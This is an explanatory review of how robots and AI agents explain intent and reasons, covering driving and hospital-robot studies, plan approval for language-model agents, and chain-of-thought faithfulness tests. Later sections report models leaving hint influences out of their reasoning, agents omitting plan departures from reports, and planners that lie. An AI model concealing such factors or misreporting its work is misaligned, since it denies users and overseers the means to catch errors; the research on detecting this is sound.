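A robot takes longer to state its intent and its reason than its intent alone. The hospital robot had to start saying "I am going left to the pharmacy" six metres before the junction to give the nurse time to step aside. Adding "because the main corridor is blocked" takes about two more seconds. If she waits for the end of the message before moving, the robot has to start at eight metres, which leaves more time for its plan to change before it turns.

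The robot can avoid most of this conflict by announcing the turn before the reason. The nurse can then start moving while the robot is still giving the reason, so six metres is enough. If the reason comes first, she hears "left" two seconds later.

### Before or after the action

In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a driving simulator. Each person took four drives in a simulated car that drove itself, and on each drive the car did three unexpected things, such as changing lanes or taking a new route. On one drive it explained nothing. On the other three, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, explained it within a second afterward, or explained what it proposed to do and then asked for permission.

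Participants reported the most trust in the car when it explained its actions beforehand (p = 0.013 against no explanation, 0.018 against explaining afterwards and 0.04 against asking permission). Explaining afterwards did not bring a similar gain. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the drives. Participants also rated the car that asked permission as less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted, perhaps because asking made it seem unable to decide.

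Du and colleagues conclude that an explanation has to come before the action to raise trust. But their messages contained both intent and reasons, as in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." After the car has changed lanes, the passenger already knows what it did, and only the reason is new. The early messages may therefore have raised trust more because they announced the manoeuvre. The events also differed between conditions, which may account for some of the difference in trust. For example, the car gave its explanation in advance for an oversized vehicle, and afterwards for a truck that had stopped abruptly.

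These passengers had nothing else to do, so the lack of any effect on workload also does not show that listening would take no effort for someone busy, such as a nurse carrying a tray.

Late explanations may still help users learn how a system works. Du and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Körber and colleagues in which a car explained why it had asked the driver to take over. The explanation didn't significantly raise trust, but drivers felt they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. This suggests that a system could announce an action beforehand and give a longer explanation later, when there is time.

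### Choosing what to say when time is short

In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi varied the length and timing of a robot's messages. They recruited 85 people online and kept 58 after quality checks. Participants watched four videos of a robot moving or folding cloth, put clips from each video in order, and answered questions about what the robot intended and what they had expected. The combined score, from 0 to 8, measures how well people can follow and anticipate the robot's behaviour.

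| Messages | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 6.63 |
| Short, throughout | 10 | 7.19 |
| Detailed, throughout | 14 | 5.75 |
| Short, only for unexpected actions | 8 | 5.95 |
| Detailed, only for unexpected actions | 6 | 6.73 |

(The group sizes add up to 59, one more than the stated total.)

The abstract concludes that a short explanation is enough to improve transparency, but none of the differences was significant, and the only tests printed in the paper compare the videos with each other. The messages also contained hardly any reasons. One short message was "Folding the cloth", and one detailed message was "Taking one end of the cloth to fold". Even if a larger study found the same pattern, it would show that short descriptions of an action work better than long ones, which isn't evidence about giving reasons.

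A robot with time for one sentence could instead choose the sentence that tells this particular listener the most. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, propose a way to calculate this. The robot keeps an estimate of which plans the listener thinks it might be carrying out, and scores each possible statement by its information gain:

Information gain = log P(true plan, given the statement) − log P(true plan)

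The best statements about a plan are true of that plan and of few others. Suppose the hospital robot is going to the pharmacy, but the nurse thinks it is equally likely to be going to the pharmacy, the laboratory, the kitchen or the lifts. Three of the routes, including the one to the pharmacy, begin with a left turn, but only the pharmacy trip involves collecting antibiotics. "I will turn left" raises the probability the nurse gives the true plan from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of about 0.4 bits. "I will collect antibiotics" raises it to 1, a gain of 2 bits.

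Persiani and Hellström ran the method on standard planning problems and found that it tends to state goal-achieving actions early. In their user study, people imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking for its plan. They understood the robot's goal much sooner when it used the method than when it listed its actions in order or in reverse.

However, the formula measures how much a statement reveals about the whole plan, and the nurse at the junction urgently needs to know only which way the robot will turn. If she knows the building, she can infer from "I will collect antibiotics" that it will turn left. A visitor would be better off hearing about the turn itself, even though that statement provides only 0.4 bits. Designers could fix this by scoring statements on how much they reveal about what the robot will do in the next few seconds.

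Another remedy is to break up a long explanation. In work by Zakershahrak and colleagues (2019), cited by Nair and colleagues, a robot gives a complex explanation in parts while it carries out the task, to reduce the listener's mental effort at any one moment.

### Behaving as expected or explaining

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what people expect, even if another plan would be better. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine this option with model reconciliation, so that the planner chooses its behaviour and its explanation together. It looks for the plan and the set of corrections that minimise:

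Number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

Both costs are calculated with the robot's own model, so the second term measures what the robot gives up, not how far the plan departs from the observer's expectations. A separate condition covers those expectations by requiring the plan to be the best one in the observer's model once she has accepted the corrections. The weight α sets how many corrections the robot will make to save one unit of cost.

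Suppose the hospital robot has three routes to the pharmacy. The nurse thinks the main corridor is clear and would take the robot four minutes. In fact a trolley is in the way, and edging past it would bring the trip to 16 minutes. The side corridor takes eight minutes. A shortcut through the storeroom takes six, but the nurse believes its two doors don't open for robots. The robot has to tell her about the trolley to make the side corridor look best. To make the shortcut look best, it also has to tell her that both doors open for robots.

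| Route | Minutes | Corrections | Total if α = 0.1 | Total if α = 0.5 | Total if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 16 | 0 | **1.0** | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Side corridor | 8 | 1 | 1.2 | **2.0** | 5.0 |
| Storeroom | 6 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | **3.0** |

The robot takes the main corridor in silence when α is below 1/8, takes the side corridor with one correction when α is between 1/8 and 1, and explains the shortcut in full when α is above 1. At α = 0.5, a correction is worth two minutes of delay.

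A low α suits a machine that can't communicate easily, such as a Mars rover or a robot in a collapsed building. A middle value could help after a software update, when the robot might reveal a few of its new abilities at a time and otherwise behave as before. A high α suits urgent deliveries.

A low α can be dangerous, though. The robot with the drip stand needed one correction to justify a detour that saved 6 units of cost. With α below 1/6, the formula makes the robot take the direct route and hit the wall to avoid giving that correction. Designers should therefore exclude unsafe plans before the planner compares the rest.

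Even when α is zero, a robot may still have to explain itself, because the plan the observer expects may be impossible. In a demonstration with a disaster robot, rubble blocked the route its commander expected. The robot could clear a different passage and explain one change to the map, or take its own best route and explain three changes.

The map study with 27 commanders also tested this trade-off. Each participant saw 12 maps, and on some of them the robot's best route gave way to the route that looked best on the commander's map or to a compromise. The averages show what each choice cost the robot:

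| Robot's choice | Corrections | Cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best route | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The route that looked best to the commander | None | 16 |

People asked for explanations less often when the route looked best on their own map. They asked about the compromise route roughly as often as about the robot's best route, since both looked wrong to them. The compromise shortened the explanation but did not prevent the interruption. If the nurse minds stopping to listen more than she minds a long message, a compromise helps her little, and the robot may as well take its best route. The formula leaves this out because it counts corrections but not the effort of asking, listening and thinking. The study recorded only 25 compromise cases, so the comparison is rough.

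The participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked for explanations much more readily. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning α for each person. That would take little extra computing, since one search works for every value of α, but the search can be slow. In a bartending problem with ten differences between the models, it took about an hour and a half.

People's expectations also change as they watch a robot. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) presents a planner that predicts these changes instead of assuming fixed expectations. In the paper's evaluation, its plans met people's expectations more efficiently than plans from existing methods.

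### The right action with the wrong reason

A machine that gives reasons can do the right thing and still explain it wrongly. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied the effect of such errors on 232 people who watched videos of a self-driving car. The analysis covers 24 scenarios in which the car drove correctly. Each participant saw every scenario assigned to them three times, with identical driving but different messages:

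- An accurate message might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- A message with the wrong reason would be "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- A message with the wrong action and the wrong reason would be "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
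| Chose to rely on the car and not take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the columns was significant (p < 0.001). A wrong reason alone cut the share of people who would rely on the car by a third. Confidence in the driving also fell, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving never changed.

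The viewers' reaction may have been sensible. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misidentified the pedestrian, and next time the mistake could affect how it drives. But if separate software writes the messages, the error may be unrelated to the driving, and the viewer can't tell which is true. The nurse has the same problem when the robot says it is avoiding a corridor because of a blockage that she knows isn't there. Its map may be wrong, or it may be avoiding the corridor for some other reason.

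The wrong reason lowered confidence by 1.48 points, and adding the wrong action lowered it by another 0.84. These figures don't show that reasons matter more, because the wrong action was tested only in messages that already gave a wrong reason. Kaufman and colleagues left out the combination of a wrong action and a correct reason as implausible, but a car could detect a pedestrian correctly and still announce the wrong manoeuvre.

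Some evidence suggests that the action is important. Messages that named the wrong action lowered confidence by a further 0.45 points when the manoeuvre they described would have caused a crash. Some participants also commented that a wrong action worried them more than a wrong reason, although they rated accuracy as about equally important for both.

These effects may differ in size for real passengers, because participants were at no risk and saw the same drive with correct and incorrect messages, which made the errors easy to notice. Their general trust in self-driving cars didn't fall over the session, though they felt less able to understand why such cars make decisions. The study had no version without explanations, so it can't show how many errors make explaining worse than saying nothing.

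The obvious remedy is to make explanations more accurate. Kaufman and colleagues also suggest separate indicators for the driving system and the explanation system, so that passengers know the car can still drive when its explanations fail. They have not tested this, and they warn that it would mislead people if the two systems share components. A less specific reason may be safer. For example, "Someone is crossing the road" is true whether the person is walking or cycling, and it explains the braking equally well. If the software can't determine the reason, it can announce only the action.

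### When to withhold intent

Revealing a machine's intent can harm the people it serves. A hospital robot that announces it is going to collect morphine could help a thief, and one that says "I am going to the cancer ward for Mr Hill" discloses private information about Mr Hill. Carmakers have raised a similar worry that lamps marking vehicles as automated could help cargo thieves identify them.

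Hiding a goal from a determined opponent takes more than an ambiguous route. Chakraborti and colleagues' survey of interpretable behaviour distinguishes private plans from secure ones. If a robot takes a corridor that leads to both the pharmacy and the laboratory, its plan is private because a watcher can't tell its destination from the route. But a thief with a copy of the software could run it once for each destination, and if only the pharmacy trip produces that route, the thief knows the goal. A secure method produces the same visible behaviour for either destination, so rerunning the software doesn't reveal the goal. In practice, a planner can often hide the goal for only part of the route, because the robot eventually has to go through a particular door.

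A robot that moves ambiguously to hide its destination from a thief also hides it from a nurse who is watching. Staff who don't know the destination can't notice that the robot is taking blood samples to the pharmacy by mistake. An ambiguous route may also be longer.

These arguments apply mainly to the goal. Bystanders need to know the robot's next move to stay safe, and the robot may be able to show it without revealing its goal. The hospital robot could show an arrow to everyone in the corridor and display its destination only to someone with a staff card. Reasons need the same care. "The main corridor is blocked" reveals very little, but "I am avoiding room 12 because of an infection" discloses a patient's condition.

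### Explanations that please

A machine can also use an explanation to make people feel better about the machine. This is easiest to justify when the listener has no decision to make. A frightened patient in the corridor may be happier with "I am taking a quieter route" than with an accurate description of the robot's obstacle map. Simplification is also unavoidable, since a minimal explanation leaves out most of the facts. Chakraborti and colleagues mention research on planners that lie to people when the plan those people expect isn't feasible.

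The argument against choosing explanations by user ratings is that people use explanations to decide when to step in. The convoy display with the highest trust rating was not the one that helped people catch the most errors. If developers keep whichever messages score best on questionnaires, they will tend to end up with messages that please users, even if nobody intends to deceive them.

Persiani and Hellström's formula and model reconciliation both rule out false statements. In the formula, naming an action that isn't in the plan has an information gain of minus infinity, so the robot never names one. But neither method prevents a developer from choosing the more flattering of two true reasons. Testing whether people catch errors is a better safeguard than a satisfaction survey, because a pleasing message that hides a mistake will fail the test.

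### Explaining an odd action by what comes next

Several designs try to get the benefits of both kinds of message. *Behavior Explanation as Intention Signaling in Human-Robot Teaming* (Gong and Zhang, 2018) describes a robot that speaks only before actions likely to puzzle people, and explains each action by naming the task it leads to. Its messages have the form "I will [action] in order to achieve [task]".

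The method starts from the idea that people understand an action if they can connect it to a task. Someone who has asked for coffee will connect a trip to the kitchen with making it, but not a trip to the living room, where the coffee maker happens to be. The software works in three steps:

- A statistical model predicts which task, if any, a person would connect with each action in the plan.
- If an action has no predicted task, the software tries out messages that mention one or more of the tasks that follow, at different moments shortly before the action.
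- It chooses the message and moment that give the highest probability that the person will be able to connect every remaining action with a task.

A robot that states the purpose of its action can keep its best plan, and the listener doesn't have to learn new facts about the world. This explanation is quick, but it leaves out what made the action odd. "I will go to the living room in order to make coffee" doesn't mention that the robot believes the coffee maker is there. A person who has just moved it back to the kitchen may wonder about the trip, but the robot hasn't stated the belief she would need to correct.

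Gong and Zhang tested the messages by asking 40 people to mark any of a simulated household robot's actions that seemed questionable. Half saw the actions with the messages and half without. The researchers had inserted an average of 1.75 random actions into each plan, so a perfect observer would have marked that many. Participants marked an average of 3.03 actions per plan without the messages and 2.48 with them. If they caught all the random actions, the messages reduced unjustified objections by 43%, from 1.28 to 0.73 per plan.

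However, the averages don't show which actions people marked. The messages might also have made people more willing to accept random actions, which would be undesirable. The paper reports no significance test. The researchers also trained the model on labels produced by their own rules, so it is unclear how well it would predict what puzzles real people in a less tidy house.

### Reasons on request or after a surprise

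A system can also announce its intent routinely and give reasons only when someone wants them. People's reported preferences fit this design. Han, Yanco and Phillips (2021), in *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, showed 366 people a video of a robot that had been told to hand over a cup just out of its reach. According to Nair and colleagues, participants thought the robot should explain itself, liked concise summaries, and wanted it to answer only a few follow-up questions.

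Researchers have tested parts of this design but not the whole. The map study showed participants the robot's route and gave reasons on request, but it had no group that got the reasons automatically. No user study has yet tested the kitchen robot that explains only unexpected actions. Nair and colleagues came closest to testing explanations after a surprise, with two groups that got messages only for unexpected actions, but those groups had eight and six people, too few to support a conclusion.

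A larger test should look for a weakness in this design. People ask for reasons when something looks odd, but a machine's mistake can look normal. If the nurse expects the robot to turn left, she won't ask why it does, so she won't find out that its map still shows a trolley the cleaners moved an hour ago. In the convoy experiment, reasons helped people reject wrong suggestions partly because they were on the screen without anyone having to ask. A short reason should therefore appear by default where a missed error would be serious. For a trip to the pharmacy, giving reasons only when asked is probably good enough.

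### Displays that adapt to the person

Li and colleagues propose a display that adjusts its level of detail to the user's situation awareness. The system would estimate awareness while the person works, for example from their gaze, and compare it with what the task requires. The display would add the machine's reasoning and forecasts if awareness fell too low and remove them if it was high enough. It would show more detail to beginners than to experts, and more during planning than during action.

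Li and colleagues haven't tested this proposal, and two of its rules can conflict. One calls for a longer explanation when a person's awareness drops, and the other calls for only essential information when the person has too much to do, which is often why awareness drops. If the nurse stops looking at the robot because a patient has collapsed, a longer explanation will make things worse. The system would have to distinguish someone who lacks information from someone who lacks time, and it may not be able to do so from eye movements alone.

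Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, also argues that cars should tailor their messages to the passenger and the driving situation. The study of explanation errors gives this some support, since people were less comfortable relying on the car in scenarios they considered more harmful, and those who trusted autonomous cars at the start gave higher ratings. But the study doesn't show that an adaptive car would do better, because every participant heard the same kinds of message.

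*Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020) describes a robot that infers what its partner is thinking during a real-time cooking task and adapts its explanations accordingly. This improved both the collaboration and people's opinion of the robot. To find out how much of the improvement comes from adapting the explanations, researchers would have to compare the robot with one that gives the same number and kind of explanations on a fixed schedule.

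## Language-model agents that show a plan or their reasoning

Suppose the nurse asks a software agent to book a trip to a conference in Amsterdam. A language model chooses each of the agent's actions, such as searching for flights or filling in a payment form, and ordinary software carries them out. The agent can't bump into her, so she doesn't need split-second warnings. But it can spend her money, and it may work for several minutes while she does something else.

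The agent can show her two things. One is a plan, which she can edit or approve before anything happens:

1. Find a flight from London to Amsterdam on Tuesday evening.
2. Find a hotel within walking distance of the conference centre.
3. Book both and pay with the saved card.

The other is reasoning text, or chain of thought, which the model writes while working towards an answer or action. For this trip it might include "The 17:10 flight costs £20 more but lands before the last train, so I'll take it." Providers often show users a summary instead of the full text.

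The plan communicates intent, and the reasoning text mainly communicates reasons. A BDI agent can look up the belief that led it to choose its plan, but a language model has no such record. It generates the sentence about the last train word by word, like all its text, and might have chosen the same flight even if the trains ran all night.

### Editing and approving a plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that asks users to approve its plans. A lead model writes the plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. A plan written as a computer program would be more flexible, but fewer people could read it. The user can rewrite the steps, ask for a new plan or accept the current one, and the agent does nothing until they accept. If the plan stops working halfway through, the lead model drafts another and asks for approval again.

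Editing the plan lets people add what they know. The nurse may know that the conference discount applies only on the organisers' hotel page, and she can add that to step 2 before the agent spends ten minutes on the wrong site.

In Magentic-UI, some actions need the user's approval even after the user has approved the plan. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, another language model determines whether the user must approve.

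Twelve people tried the system for an hour, supervising three tasks at once. Seven edited plans before the agent started, usually to add personal preferences rather than to fix mistakes. Three were disappointed that the agent didn't adopt their changes. Half of the participants thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

Some participants noticed a doubtful step and let it pass. One saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. A study of 12 people can't show how common this is, but it does show that people can notice a problem without acting on it.

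Mozannar and colleagues also report that help from a simulated user raised the agent's success rate on 162 test questions from 30.3% to 51.9%. The simulated user was a second language model with access to a human-written solution plan for each question, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The gain shows how much a well-informed helper could add, but not whether people catch errors in plans.

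### Trust in plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent running on GPT-3.5, now an old model, handled six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half the participants could edit its plans, and about half of each group could check and correct each action as the agent carried out the plan. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's initial plan was flawed and three for which it was sound. They asked all participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

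The table covers the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions. (The paper reports how often trust matched the quality of the plan, and the third column converts those scores into the share who trusted it.)

| Task | Quality of the plan (1–5) | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
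| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time on average and the sound ones 87%. Their trust was also almost unrelated to whether the task succeeded.

The currency plan failed because it put two transactions into one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so it carried out only one of the transactions. The Japan plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have caught that error by reading the plan. Across the study, about a third of the tasks with a high-quality plan still had the wrong outcome (235 of 717). In nearly all of these, the agent either filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

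He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans mislead people into trusting an agent that is wrong. The table supports this, with caveats. Their measure treats trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, though that plan usually worked, and trust in the Japan plan as correct, though that plan almost never worked. All three flawed plans were also for tasks that people considered riskier, so the study can't fully separate the effects of risk and plan quality. The currency plan's flaw was in its format, which made it harder to spot than a flight to the wrong city would have been, even though participants had read about the one-action rule in a tutorial.

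Letting people edit the plans helped in one task and hurt in others. In the currency task, it raised the share of correct outcomes from zero to between 10% and 13%. In the alarm task, where the plan was already right, it lowered that share from 95% to 75% among people who couldn't intervene later. Editing lowered the average quality of all three sound plans. Across all six tasks, it had no significant effect on outcomes.

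Checking the actions one by one was more useful for the trip to Japan. It raised the share of correct outcomes from about 5% to over 20%, because people could reject the wrong itinerary when it appeared. More than three-quarters of outcomes were still wrong. Editing and checking each added to people's mental workload and made them less confident about the stage they had been involved in.

Both studies suggest that approving a plan is a good way for the nurse to state her preferences but a poor way for her to find errors. Newer agents presumably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but that may not help people find the ones that remain. A future study could add a short reason to each step, because such reasons helped people in the convoy experiment reject wrong suggestions when they had a fact to check against.

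### Testing reasoning text with hints

To check whether reasoning text is faithful to the real causes of an answer, researchers often use a hint test:

- They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
- They ask again with an added hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
- If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as having influenced the answer.
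- They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The score is the share of influenced answers for which it does.

The best-known early results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used 498 questions to run a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with an overall figure of 69.7%.

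DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, but this does not show that models became more faithful between the two tests. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the provider may have updated the model.

Measured acknowledgement rates can depend heavily on the choice of judge. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for keywords and counted any match as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the main method gave an acknowledgement rate of 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%, presumably because many chains of thought name the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

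The kind of hint matters too. The table gives the main judge's results.

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

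The models acknowledged hints about rule-breaking most often and hints about consistency least often. This could be a problem for booking agents that remember earlier trips. If the nurse's agent picks a hotel because it picked the same one last year, its reasoning text may mention only the location.

These scores are also approximate because Young asked each question only once without hints, so some of the switches may have happened by chance. In those cases the hint had no influence, and the reasoning text was accurate without mentioning it.

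Users who see only the final answer get much less information. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which seems to use much of the same data, reports that in 55.4% of the cases where the hint had an influence, it was acknowledged in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it was acknowledged in neither. A summary written by the provider could also leave out the hint, so the nurse can't assume that a factor missing from the summary is also missing from the full text.

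### Preferences found in an inbox

In a hint test, the cue is usually in the user's own message, but a booking agent also reads emails, calendars and web pages. Suppose it finds an email in which the nurse told a friend she hates flying. It books a train and gives convenience as the reason in its reasoning text.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, studied this situation with 15 open-weight models. They gave each model a question on which people could reasonably disagree, along with a clue to what the user would prefer. The clue appeared with identical wording in either the user's message or the result of a tool, such as an email search. Some clues stated the preference in a summary. Others were raw emails, notes or browsing histories from which the model had to infer it.

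The researchers used a stricter standard than a mention. They counted a decision as recorded only if the chain of thought stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. They also calculated how often a model followed the preference silently:

Silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

Suppose an agent follows the preference in half its answers and mentions that decision in its reasoning for 60% of those. The decision is then missing from the reasoning for the other 40%, which is 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4).

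All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also silently followed the clue more often when it came from a tool, by 3 to 21 points. The models recorded fewer decisions with raw material than with summaries, even when they had rated the two about equally clear.

Following an unstated preference can be helpful, and the nurse may be glad not to fly. But if the email is three years old, she may have got over her fear since then, and she can't correct the agent's inference unless she knows it made one.

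Asking the agent to name its sources doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap between how often models silently followed clues from tools and clues in the user's message narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed partly because they silently followed clues in the user's message more often than before.

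These effects may be larger or smaller for travel. The questions were about topics such as politics and ethics, and the researchers inserted the tool results themselves, so no model had decided to open an email. Still, the pattern was the same in every model, so it is a reasonable warning about agents that read their users' files.

### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests are too harsh. They say a short text can't list everything that influenced a model's answer, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false.

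They first ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the influenced cases as unfaithful. They then tested those cases in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had been contributing to it, even though it never mentioned the hint. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, with a maximum of 60%. In another test, they trained a model to forget individual steps of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the cases they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

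They also generated many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% for one model with 16 attempts but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the models were leaving things out because of limited space. If each attempt had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 90% (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.9). But the nurse reads only one chain of thought, and a text that leaves out the decisive factor most of the time isn't much use to her, whatever the reason.

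The argument is partly about what "faithful" means. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three properties the word can cover. Reasoning text is sufficient if it reduces uncertainty about the answer, and necessary if altering it changes the answer. It is complete if an observer who has read it would learn little more about the answer from the original question. The sentence about the convenient train could be necessary but incomplete if the old email prompted the model to write it and the model then used it to reach its answer.

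Whether it matters that the text is incomplete depends on what it leaves out. The nurse loses nothing if the agent doesn't mention that it compared six airlines, but if it doesn't mention the email, she loses the chance to correct that part.

### What people do with reasoning text

Even faithful reasoning text helps only if readers can find the mistakes in it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The researchers recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. In the error-finding part, each participant saw one problem in all six formats. Some solutions contained one error the researchers had inserted, and participants had to pick the faulty step or report that there wasn't one.

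| Format | Liked it best | Located the error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| The most common of several solutions | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

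The format most people liked best was one of the worst for finding errors. Lim and colleagues suggest that structure can make reasoning look more useful while hiding errors or drawing attention to the wrong place. They also note that the formats differed in length and wording, which may account for some of the gap.

The percentages come from small groups. Each person judged each format once, so 95.5% would fit 21 of 22 people, and 57.1% would fit 12 of 21. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in false alarms is less certain, because 7.7% and 19.2% would fit two and five people out of 26.

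Participants read finished solutions and had nothing to authorise, so the study didn't test plan approval. It still gives developers a reason to be careful about showing a plan and reasoning together, because a tidy plan at the top of the nurse's screen could make the reasoning below it look sounder than it is.

People may also judge reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of thought with inserted flaws and found that those who agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it more were less likely to detect the flaws. Readers were poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because they filled them in themselves. If the nurse already likes the hotel, she may not notice that the agent never checked whether it was within walking distance.

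Better presentation doesn't necessarily solve this. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites one study in which highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made wrong answers more persuasive, and another in which people gave higher ratings without performing any better. Viewers were less willing to rely on a car that drove correctly but gave wrong reasons. They could compare those reasons with the road they saw, but someone reading an agent's reasoning often has nothing to compare it with.

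### Checking a plan against the record

The nurse can compare the agent's plan with what it did. If the agent's software logs searches, clicks and payments, she can see whether it looked for Tuesday flights and whether it paid for anything that wasn't in the plan. Another program could make the same comparison for thousands of trips.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) studies such comparisons directly in household simulations, websites and software engineering, and measures the process as well as the result. The process matters because a booking could succeed even though the agent took a step that the nurse never approved.

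*From Plan to Action* (2026) goes further by changing the plan. Its coding agents normally have instructions to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a fix and test it. The study also runs them with no plan, with steps added, removed or reordered, and with regular reminders. Comparing these runs helps to show whether the plan has any effect, because an agent that acts the same with and without its plan isn't following it, even if its actions match every step.

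A log can also show what an agent leaves out of its report. Suppose the hotel website rejects the nurse's discount code and the agent books the room at full price. The agent's report, "Your hotel is booked," is true, but the nurse will probably assume she got the discount because it was in the plan she approved. She has to open the log to find out that the code was rejected. An agent should therefore report departures from an approved plan without being asked.

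Developers can look for bad behaviour on a larger scale. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But eWeek's article *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can behave better in such evaluations while becoming harder to monitor through its chain of thought.

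### Changing the cause to test a reason

A log can show that the agent looked up the last train before it chose the 17:10 flight, but not whether the train affected that choice. To find out, someone has to change the train timetable and see whether the agent chooses another flight.

Developers need to rerun the agent many times because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose they run it 20 times with the real timetable and 20 times with trains that run all night. If it picks the 17:10 flight 18 times in the first set and 17 times in the second, the last train had little or no influence. If it picks that flight only four times in the second set, the stated reason was probably real.

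The nurse can't easily do this herself, because flight prices change between runs and she would have to pay for a ticket each time a run was completed. Developers can use website copies that don't take payments.

The same approach works when the output is a number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests models that estimate the probability of future events. It removes real evidence from the prompt or inserts misleading evidence, then measures how far the forecast moves. If the forecast shifts a lot but the reasoning text stays the same, the text has left out something that affected the forecast.

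The agent may also have had two sufficient reasons, like the robot that faced both a narrow gap and a locked door. If the 17:10 flight was also the only one with a free seat, developers would have to remove each reason separately, then both.

Reading an agent's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether a factor affected its choice, even when the reasoning mentions that factor. Suppose the agent writes that one hotel pays the booking site a higher commission and that this shouldn't affect the choice, then books that hotel.

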